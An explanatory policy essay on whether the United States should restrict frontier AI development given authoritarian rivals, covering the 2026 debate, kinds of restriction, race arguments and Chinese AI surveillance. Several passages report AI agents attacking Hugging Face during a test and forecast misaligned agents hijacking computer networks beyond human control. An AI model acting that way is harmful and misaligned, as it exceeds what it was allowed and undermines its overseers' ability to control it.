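# Whether the United States should restrict AI development when its rivals are authoritarian

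## What it would mean for the United States to restrict AI

American companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the world, and Chinese companies build their nearest rivals. Congress has passed no comprehensive law on how fast or how carefully American companies may develop AI. Opponents of such a law, or of any other restriction, regularly object that China is an authoritarian state that would not stop and would take the lead.

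On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up (Amodei, 2026). President Donald Trump responded the next day, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, Associated Press).

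Other senior Republicans took the same line with more qualifications. House Speaker Mike Johnson told television interviewers that AI needed "some guardrails", then said two days later that a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China and that the companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they build, but he too put staying ahead of China first. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays Johnson's later remarks and Bessent's from Reuters reports. The Chinese commentators Qi interviewed saw no real dispute in Washington, because they thought the executives who wanted to slow down and the officials who refused shared the aim of containing China.

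The American camps did not divide neatly along party or industry lines. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted Congress to act to slow development, though Superville and Tang noted that neither he nor Johnson offered concrete steps. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, called Amodei's proposals "pretty sensible", according to The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’*. Amodei himself accepted part of the objection, writing in his essay that refusing to build the technology could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

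### The risk behind the call to slow down

Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people can no longer stop. It differs from misuse, where a person directs a system to do harm. Developers train AI systems on data and feedback, and cannot yet tell from examining a trained system what it will pursue in a new situation. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself over many steps, may therefore take actions nobody asked for. OpenAI's agents did so in the summer of 2026, when they attacked the software platform Hugging Face during a test. Amodei cited that attack as one of his two reasons for changing his mind. The other was that companies now use AI systems to help build the next ones, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could move faster than efforts to check the results. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI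 development* reports his forecast that within six to twelve months, powerful misaligned agents could set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is one executive's estimate, and no measurement supports it directly.

Some officials reject the risk outright. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and said that robots would not take over the world. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, accused the executives of regulatory capture, meaning that they wanted rules that would protect them from newer competitors. The charge may be fair, but a self-interested warning can still be correct. Hassett took a milder position, calling AI safety a "solvable problem", which concedes that there is a problem. The disagreement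 matters because somebody who puts the chance of losing control at nearly zero has little reason to give up even a week of progress for safety.

### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems that qualify change every few months. Developers train and run them with compute, which means chips and computing time. A restriction here is any binding rule or commitment that slows, stops or places conditions on the development of frontier AI. A promise that a company can drop without penalty is not binding, so it does not count as a restriction.

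A country's lead is how many months or years its best AI systems are ahead of another country's. Burning a lead means using some or all of that time for safety work instead of further capability. Suppose American systems are eight months ahead and Chinese progress continues at its present rate. A rule that delays American developers by three months would leave them five months ahead, while a delay of a year would put them four months behind. Most of the practical argument over restriction is about what the real numbers are.

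Trump's slogan that the winner of AI wins everything is true only if a lead in AI becomes a decisive advantage, a superiority large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. The victory is permanent only if there is also lock-in, a political order made so secure by technology that nobody can remove it. A lead can matter for trade or for defense against hackers without producing either of these. In that case, a country that loses the lead for a while can try to win it back.

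The objection also contains a judgment about who should hold such power. A responsible steward is a state that neither abuses advanced AI, at home or abroad, nor handles it carelessly. A state can do one without the other. A government might run its laboratories carefully but use the AI they build to watch and silence its own citizens, and a free country might let its companies cause an accident.

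### Five kinds of restriction

"Restricting AI" covers measures that vary widely in how much they would burden developers. The lightest are transparency rules, which require developers to disclose how they manage risks but otherwise let them build what they like. For example, California's SB 53, signed by Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state.

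Testing before release goes a step further, because an outsider examines the model before customers get it. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which companies give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before they release it (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The scheme is voluntary (Williams, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order*), so it is an example of pre-release testing but not a restriction in the sense above.

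Under a licensing system, a developer may not train or release a model above some threshold until a regulator gives permission. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed such a system under an independent oversight body in September 2023, but Congress never enacted it.

Some restrictions would limit the rate of AI progress. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, Amodei has suggested a cap on the speed of recursive self-improvement, among other international measures. He has said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. Other restrictions would halt it. The best-known proposal of this kind is the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.

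The objection about China is much stronger against some of these restrictions than others. A halt would shorten the American lead by a month for every month it lasted. Requiring developers to publish a safety plan takes some staff time but hardly affects the lead, so Johnson's point about a moratorium is no argument against it. Testing before release falls between the two, but a developer that waits 30 days to sell a model can still use it internally, including to build its successor. If recursive self-improvement is the main danger, a check at release comes late. This is presumably why Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, where they can examine training as well as finished models.

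### Federal policy in December 2026

Under the definition above, the federal government has adopted no general restriction on frontier AI. It has voluntary arrangements, and it has spent a year trying to stop the states from going further.

The most prominent arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on September 29. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI.) The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent company of Musk's xAI. They promised internal controls on their models and outside audits. On December 3 they met officials and agreed on deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. By January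 31, 2027, it is to set minimum standards for its controls and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance. No regulator can fine a company that misses these deadlines. The accord could still have an indirect legal effect, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Its *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign.

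On the same day, Trump signed an executive order that does less than its title, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", suggests. It tells federal agencies to change their vocabulary and starts work on a new legal definition of the technology. Arnold & Porter found that it imposes no obligations on private parties and no penalties. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump thinks more law is unnecessary because the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, as he wrote in a post reproduced in Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*.

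The administration has been less relaxed toward the states. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 a White House framework asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes both and notes that neither is a statute. In February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate to oppose a state bill that would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill died in the Senate, and Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) credits the letter with helping to stop it. The bill's transparency duties were the lightest kind of restriction and would have slowed nobody much, so fear of losing to China can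 hardly explain such firm opposition. The more natural explanation is the one industry groups give, that fifty different sets of state rules would be a burden.

The leading proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July with cosponsors from both parties. Its requirements include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The original text would also have barred states from imposing new duties of the same kind. On November 19, one of the cosponsors, Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline that would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the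 Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She may also add audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not agreed to her changes.

The midterm elections of November 3 made a federal law restricting AI more likely. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. But ending a filibuster takes 60 senators, and neither majority is close to the two thirds needed to override a veto. A binding federal restriction before 2029 therefore needs either Trump's signature or a large number of Republican votes. As of December 2, states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI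 Regulation*.

Export controls, which legally limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to named countries, are the one area where Washington is tightening binding rules. They slow the rival's development, not America's own. On November 16 the Commerce Department moved to close a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centers. But Lau and colleagues report that by May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped yet.

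### Restricting alone and restricting together

A unilateral restriction is one that the United States adopts whatever its rivals do. A coordinated restriction binds the United States and at least one rival. An agreement among American, British and Japanese companies would be coordinated in the everyday sense but unilateral with regard to China, because it would bind no rival. Some restrictions fall in between, such as a law that lapses if Chinese developers fail to match it.

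Much of the autumn's argument failed to distinguish unilateral restrictions from mutual ones. Johnson's claim that a moratorium would forfeit the American edge is about a unilateral moratorium. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, told interviewers that he hoped for "mutual slowing" with China. Johnson's point does not answer him. The proper reply would be that China would refuse an agreement, or would sign one and then cheat.

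Trump opposes both kinds. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported, although he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, did agree that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. The slogan about winning is not by itself a reason to refuse coordinated limits, because if both countries slow down equally, the one in front stays in front. Chinese critics dislike the idea for that reason. Ma Jihua, one of the commentators in the Global Times article, said that a country struggling to keep its lead will naturally want everyone else to slow down.

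### Why China is the main case

Regime type refers to how a state's rulers are chosen and constrained, and the contrast here is between democratic and authoritarian states. In a democracy, voters can remove the government in competitive elections, and courts, legislatures and a free press limit what it can do between elections. China has one ruling party, no competitive national elections and no courts independent of that party. Regime type is a matter of degree and can change. Knowing a state's regime type is not enough to predict how it would handle a particular technology.

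China is the main case because it is the only authoritarian rival near the frontier. Qi, writing in a state newspaper, cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. The newspaper has an incentive to choose a flattering figure, and other measures favor the United States more. Kumari, drawing on reporting by Fortune, writes that American companies are still months ahead in performance and that the United States holds 74 percent of the world's compute. On either account, China is close enough that a long American pause could plausibly put it ahead.

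Russian companies train large models, but no developer in Russia, Iran or North Korea is known to have built one that competes with the best American or Chinese systems. An American restriction would not put any of these countries in the lead. They matter more as users of AI, since Chinese companies publish strong models that anyone may download, and a government that cannot train a frontier system may still try to steal one.

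## The argument that democracies must build advanced AI first

Politicians and executives usually put the objection about China in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. Someone will build advanced AI, whatever the United States does.
2. The country that leads in AI will gain great power over the others.
3. An authoritarian state in the lead would be a worse steward of that power than the United States.
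4. If the United States restricted its developers, the lead would pass to an authoritarian state.
5. The harm from this would be greater than the safety gained from the restriction.

Each premise depends on further claims. Premise 1 has to hold soon, because if nobody else could build advanced AI for twenty years, the United States would have time to go slowly. Premise 2 requires that a lead turn into power before the rival catches up. Premise 3 is a comparison, so evidence of Chinese abuses supports it only together with evidence that the United States would do better. Premise 4 requires that the rival keep going and that the restriction delay the United States by more than its lead, so it applies mainly to strict unilateral restrictions. Premise 5 requires some estimate of how likely and how bad the two dangers are. The other premises don't have to be certain, since a modest chance of a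 terrible outcome can be reason enough to act, but every doubt about them reduces the expected harm from falling behind.

### Who has made the argument

American companies were using parts of the argument that democracies must build advanced AI first years before ChatGPT. In 2018 Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The investor Marc Andreessen later used the fear of Chinese dominance to oppose AI safety regulation in general.

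Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most dramatic version of the argument in June 2024, in an essay series called *Situational Awareness*. His chapter "The free world must prevail" relies mainly on premise 2, the power that comes with a lead. He expected AI companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best human scientists, and to run so many copies of it that decades of military research would take a few years. He compared the resulting advantage to the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while at least 20,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, because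 new sensors and drones could find and destroy that country's submarines and missile launchers.

The analogy supports less than Aschenbrenner needs. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained its troops to use them, whereas a country with better AI would still have to manufacture whatever the AI designed. Aschenbrenner replies that robot factories would soon do the manufacturing, but that is a further prediction. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how, in Amodei's version of the argument, a small advantage in models becomes military domination when factories, energy and alliances also count. He then asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. This is a serious problem for the whole argument, because the more power advanced AI gives to whoever has it, the worse a loss of control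 would be and the more a safety restriction is worth.

In a July 2024 Washington Post article, Sam Altman described a choice between an AI future led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one, and wrote that "there is no third option" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat*). He warned that authoritarian governments, if they led in AI, would use it to keep themselves in power, force companies to hand over user data and develop new cyberweapons. He proposed securing the laboratories, building many more data centers and power plants, setting rules for exports and investment, and creating international norms. His later warnings went beyond this two-way choice. By September 2026, according to Kumari, he was also warning about too much power in the hands of one person or company.

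In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and block its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the competition than facing a stronger opponent. Amodei took the term from a forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy would damage American security whatever one's political preferences. He argued that it matters little whether a democracy builds the systems first if nobody can control them.

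Amodei has since moved partway toward his critics. The slowdown he proposed in his September 2026 essay must be short enough to keep the United States ahead of China, so premise 4 does not count against it. Some reject even this limited slowdown. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump and his slogan about winning.

Vice President Vance has applied the argument to a pause. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well, and Americans could then be "enslaved" to Chinese AI. His answer combines premise 4 with a fear of foreign domination. But premise 5 is hardest to defend in the situation Douthat described, because a government that keeps building when control is already slipping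 may lose control to its own AI before China can beat it.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

The most detailed statement of this argument is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026). Anthropic expects AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" by 2028 and describes two ways the world might look by then.

In its preferred scenario, Washington has closed the gaps in export controls and made distillation much harder. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one, which Chinese laboratories do with American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. American systems in this scenario are 12 to 24 months ahead, and their lead is growing. When an American laboratory reaches a major new capability in 2028, China doesn't reach a similar one until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to fix weaknesses in their networks and write the rules for AI.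 Chinese companies find few customers outside a small group of autocracies, and the United States has enough leverage to draw Beijing into cooperation on AI governance.

In the paper's pessimistic scenario, the United States has not closed the gaps. Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, but China gains power because its economy and armed forces adopt AI faster. Its hackers get into critical infrastructure in most countries, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap AI services across poorer countries from data centers full of older chips.

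Anthropic thinks the harm could occur even if China does not win. It also avoids the strongest form of premise 2, in which one side wins suddenly and totally. The company dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and it expects a continuing contest in which adoption and exports matter as well as model quality. This view is more plausible, but it also makes a temporary loss of the lead less frightening.

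The scenarios give little reason to oppose safety rules, because no American safety rule causes the bad outcome. China catches up by using American chips and copying American models. Anthropic asks for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for exports of American AI, and it argues that a large lead makes caution possible. It warns that in a close contest, companies would skip safety tests and governments would hesitate to regulate. Aschenbrenner similarly argued that a country two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical moment to check that its systems were safe, but a country two months ahead could not. The two longest versions of the argument therefore support building a lead and then giving up part of it for safety. Vance and Trump draw a different conclusion from much the same premises.

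Anthropic compares only these two futures. It does not describe one in which an American company loses control of its systems or one in which both countries slow down, so the comparison cannot show that premise 5 is true. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, which would hold back foreign competitors and protect its models from copying.

### Whether someone will build it anyway

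People often assert Premise 1 without defending it. Tegmark describes a camp within AI safety that believes superintelligence is inevitable and concludes that its own group had better build it. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, collects evidence against inevitability. It lists technologies of great apparent value that people have slowed or avoided because of worries about safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. In the 1970s, scientists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, halted some of their own experiments until they had agreed on precautions. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, though no treaty binds all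 countries and either might make a country more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist there who edited babies' genes.

Governments have also given up weapons. States have started or considered more than thirty nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each dropped plans for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, even though an attempt at a treaty against them failed. Edward Teller, the American physicist who helped develop the hydrogen bomb, wanted a bomb with a yield of ten billion tons of TNT, but nobody built it. This list is probably incomplete, since unbuilt technologies leave few records.

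Past decisions to forgo military technologies are weak guides to AI. Governments often dropped a weapon because it was expensive or because they already had something better, so they gave up little. Many countries that went without nuclear weapons had an ally that would defend them with its own. The United States and the Soviet Union, which feared each other most, built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. AI also earns money at every stage of improvement, whereas a nuclear-powered aircraft earns nothing until it flies. And no single institution can cancel AI research the way a defense ministry can cancel its own weapons program.

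Biological weapons are the closest case to premise 4. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive program in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against such weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its program. Supporters of the argument can fairly cite this as proof that an authoritarian rival may not follow. But the United States did not fall under Soviet domination. It still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germs turned out to be hard to use in war. The episode is therefore reassuring about AI only if AI is also less decisive than Aschenbrenner expects.

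Grace also considers whether a rival would want to build dangerous AI at all. In her simplest model, two players each hold 10 units of value, building uses up 1 unit, and a player that builds alone takes everything the other has. Building is then the better move whatever the other side does, which makes this an ordinary arms race. Grace then adds a chance that any building destroys everything both players hold. If that chance is 50 percent, a player that builds alone loses 1 unit on average, because the possible gain and loss cancel out, leaving only the unit used to build. But if the rival is building, a player that holds back loses all 10 units whether or not ruin follows, which is worse than building too, so each side does best by copying the other.

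Grace's payoffs imply that both players should always build if the chance of ruin is below 45 percent, and that neither should if it is above 90 percent. In between, each should do what the other does. Grace says she made up the numbers, and in them extinction is no worse than losing to the rival. If extinction were ten times worse, a player whose rival held back would have reason to hold back too once the chance of ruin passed about 8 percent. In practice, governments act on the risk they believe in. Trump calls the danger a hoax, and a Chinese government that agreed would keep building however great the real danger was.

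Some China specialists doubt that Beijing is also trying to build advanced AI first. In *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, a New York Times podcast episode, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said he finds it hard to speak of a race because the two countries have very different goals for AI. Anthropic points out in reply that Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips, and that Chinese laboratories are pursuing frontier models. Both could be right, because a company can pursue the most capable model while its government cares more about putting AI into factories.

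On this evidence, somebody will probably build advanced AI eventually. But the stronger claim, that others will build it just as soon whatever America does, is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own account. If Chinese laboratories keep up by using American chips and copying American models, American choices affect how quickly they advance.

### Repressing, dominating and being careless

People who say an authoritarian state would be a worse steward of advanced AI may mean that it would repress its own people, dominate other countries, or handle dangerous technology carelessly. The distinction matters because these harms depend in different ways on which country leads in AI.

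One fear is that AI would let rulers repress people without relying on human enforcers. Past dictators needed soldiers, police officers and informers, some of whom could refuse orders or change sides. Aschenbrenner imagines a robotic army and police force that obey one leader perfectly, which would end the danger of coups and uprisings and could lock in that leader's rule. But a government does not need the best AI in the world to watch its own citizens. If Chinese systems a few months behind the frontier are good enough for that, an American lead does little to protect people in China. Defenders could answer that chip controls limit how much surveillance China can carry out, but the United States can keep those controls while imposing safety rules at home. Amodei has a better answer. He hopes that democracies with superior AI could give people in autocracies information and organizing tools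 that their governments cannot block. This plan would require a lead, but nobody has shown that it would work.

Domination of other countries depends much more on who is ahead. Anthropic gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026, which can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to attack American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the weaknesses. The example shows that a short lead can help an attacker, but not how far China would go. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the Chinese leadership's intentions and that it might behave responsibly abroad. Robert Wright, in Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, thought conquest extremely improbable and saw no obvious reason for China to strangle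 an American economy that buys its goods.

Carelessness is a separate concern, because a careless state can cause a disaster even if another state is ahead. Anthropic cites the small number of Chinese laboratories that publish safety tests. But in 2023 Wright pointed to Chinese AI rules stricter than anything then planned in the West, which he attributed to authoritarian rulers' tendency to fear disorder. Even if Chinese developers are less careful, that does not mean American ones should hurry. Aschenbrenner himself expects that Americans would abandon caution if they had only a two-month lead. Anyone worried mainly about carelessness should also want Chinese laboratories to have good safety methods, which the United States can work on and publish without being first to build advanced AI.

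### Regime type or rivalry

Some versions of the argument hardly depend on China being authoritarian. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, opposes heavy AI regulation on the ground that technology "doesn't wait". It mentions rivals who do not share American values only in passing. Its main lesson, that weakness is dangerous, comes from the nineteenth century, when China resisted railroads and factories and then lost wars and territory. Britain, one of the countries that defeated China, had a parliament and a fairly free press, so the lesson applies even when the stronger country is not authoritarian.

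Even if the only goal is to beat a rival, developing AI faster is not always better. Wright argued that if hasty development threw American society into chaos while China stayed stable, the United States would have lost the contest. He considered this one of the more plausible ways the United States could lose.

If China had competitive elections, independent courts and a free press, but the same laboratories and army, someone would still build advanced AI, and an American restriction would reduce the American lead by just as much. The fear of repression would mostly disappear. The fear of domination would shrink, since established democracies have very rarely gone to war with one another, but not vanish, because voters can be nationalists and the dispute over Taiwan might continue. Companies would face the same commercial pressure, so there would be no obvious reason to expect fewer accidents.

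If China were a democracy, Americans would still dislike coming second. In the 1980s they feared losing the semiconductor industry to Japan, a democratic ally, and in 1987 the United States put 100 percent tariffs on some Japanese electronics. But hardly anyone would have accepted a real risk of human extinction to stay ahead of Japan. The United States would have good reasons to compete with a democratic China, but a much weaker reason to give up safety. A rival's authoritarianism matters to the argument mainly because it makes the harm in premise 5 large enough to weigh against a catastrophe.

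The best argument for giving weight to regime type rests on uncertainty about values, not on the superiority of American ones. Aschenbrenner writes that he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are. Elections, open criticism and competition allow a society to discover that it was wrong and change course, while a dictator with a perfectly obedient army could make an error permanent. Grace is less sure that the winner's nationality matters much. She suggests that any group with safe and vastly intelligent AI would have a similar chance of creating a good future, though she reports her friends' reply that some groups are more likely than others to lock in foolish values before thinking them through. Aschenbrenner's argument is strong if lock-in is a real possibility, but it would count equally against an American government that used a decisive advantage to escape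 its own courts and voters.

American chip sales to the Persian Gulf would be hard to justify if the argument's objection were to authoritarian government itself. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized the sale of tens of thousands of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, a state-owned company in Saudi Arabia. Voters in those countries cannot remove their rulers. OpenAI, whose chief executive had written forcefully against authoritarian AI, is a partner in a large data center project in Abu Dhabi. Aschenbrenner applied the objection consistently, writing in 2024 that the United States must not build its computing clusters in "dictatorships that offer easy money".

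Defenders of the sales can reply that the danger comes from authoritarian rule combined with the capacity to lead in AI. Anthropic singles out the Chinese Communist Party because the party rules the largest authoritarian state, which is also the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories near the frontier. The Gulf monarchies have no such laboratories and rely on American protection. The licenses also came with security and reporting requirements. If Washington refused them chips, the monarchies might turn to Huawei and strengthen China.

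This is a good answer to the worry about domination, although a government can always seize a data center on its own territory. It doesn't address the risk to people living under the monarchies, whose rulers could use the chips for surveillance. Anyone who defends the sales this way has to base the case against China mainly on domination or on carelessness at the frontier. Washington's approval of chip sales to China itself is harder to explain under any version of the argument.

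## Whether authoritarian states would use AI to repress and dominate

Authoritarian governments already use AI to watch, censor and arrest people. The case for denying them the lead also depends on showing either that better AI would make their rule much harder to end or that they would use it to control other countries. The evidence about repression at home is far better than the evidence about domination abroad.

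### Why rulers need people who can refuse

A dictator relies on police officers, censors and soldiers who can refuse orders, work slowly, warn the victims or join a plot, and he can never be sure how many will. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed, and in early June the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and a coup by Communist hardliners collapsed within three days.

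Most dictators face more danger from insiders than from the public. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32.

Anthropic argues that the need for human enforcers has always limited authoritarian rulers, and that powerful AI may remove this limit. The change would probably come in stages. Software that identifies dissidents reduces the need for informers. If the same software watches officers and officials, they will find it harder to organize a coup. Once armed robots and automated offices can do the enforcers' jobs, the ruler no longer needs people who might refuse orders. If AI also did most of the country's productive work, the government would not need its citizens as workers and taxpayers, so strikes would lose their force.

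Lock-in requires more than this, because dictatorships also end in other ways. Spain became a democracy within a few years of Francisco Franco's death in 1975, largely because the successor he had chosen backed reform. A ruler might try to prevent this by instructing AI systems to enforce his rules after his death. Foreign governments could still apply pressure, unless the regime dominated every country strong enough to do so. China could therefore remain a dictatorship permanently without controlling the world, but the regime would be less secure.

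Today's AI can help to find dissidents and watch officials, but no government has a robot army that could replace its soldiers. Until machines can maintain themselves, a ruler will also depend on the engineers who run them. He would also need AI that reliably obeys him, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face might be less obedient than the soldiers they replaced. A leader in a democracy could also use AI for surveillance and enforcement, though a dictator has fewer courts and opponents in his way.

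### What facial recognition did for the Chinese police

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best statistical evidence on AI and political control. It compares local governments' purchases of facial recognition with 9,267 protests, demands and threats that a global news database recorded in China between 2014 and 2020. The data include 28,023 contracts between facial recognition companies and police or other security agencies.

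Police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, usually a city and its surroundings, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. To check whether something else, such as a local economic boom, was driving both, the researchers looked at unrest they could attribute to the weather, since a thunderstorm affects whether people gather but gives the police no obvious reason of its own to buy software. The estimated effect was larger in this analysis, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

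It is harder to establish whether the purchases worked, because the police buy most where they expect most trouble. The researchers compared how different places responded to weather that usually goes with unrest. Where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more facial recognition, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where they had accumulated both more AI and more high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference. Neither did facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools, so the result is unlikely to be explained by well-run places having more technology and fewer protests.

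The staffing results are the most direct evidence on whether AI can replace human enforcers. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Software had taken over some of the enforcers' work, but the departments still needed officers to act on what it found.

A reduction of a quarter is far from lock-in. The estimate is also imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the calculation it is statistically significant only by the loosest conventional standard. The researchers measured unrest that reached the news, so they can't tell whether people had become content or afraid. They do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Their data cover protests by ordinary people but not plots by insiders, which have ended many more dictatorships.

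The companies benefited too. In the two years after its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly half. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues think one reason is that police contracts give companies access to government data, which they can also use to train commercial products. This is evidence against the idea that dictatorships stifle the innovation they need. But police video is much more useful for training facial recognition than for training a general-purpose model, so the result may not apply to frontier AI.

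### Xinjiang

China's most extreme use of surveillance technology has been in Xinjiang, the northwestern region where most Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people, live. The police there use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) describes it as linking people's identity cards to their physical characteristics and continuously checking for behavior the state associates with instability. The police have sometimes acted on its results even when these were only probabilities.

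According to a leaked police bulletin, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and placed 706 in criminal detention. Beijing says the camps were vocational training centers that prevented terrorism. The United Nations human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

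Stalin's secret police arrested about 1.5 million people in 1937 and 1938 using paper files and informers. This is evidence against Anthropic's claim that technology in Xinjiang made repression possible on a scale that humans alone could not achieve. The repression in Xinjiang also needed many people. The region advertised around 90,000 police and security jobs in the year from August 2016, according to the researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold. Software helped to choose the suspects, but people arrested them, guarded them and ran the checkpoints. Xinjiang is strong evidence that the Chinese government will use AI for mass repression when it feels threatened, but weak evidence that AI has freed the government from needing people's cooperation.

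### Language models in censorship and policing

Facial recognition is an older kind of AI that sorts images into categories. The present contest centers on large language models, which read and write text and increasingly handle images. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) examines how the Chinese state uses these models. The researchers work with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the research. The evidence includes procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and tests of Chinese models on 200 politically sensitive images.

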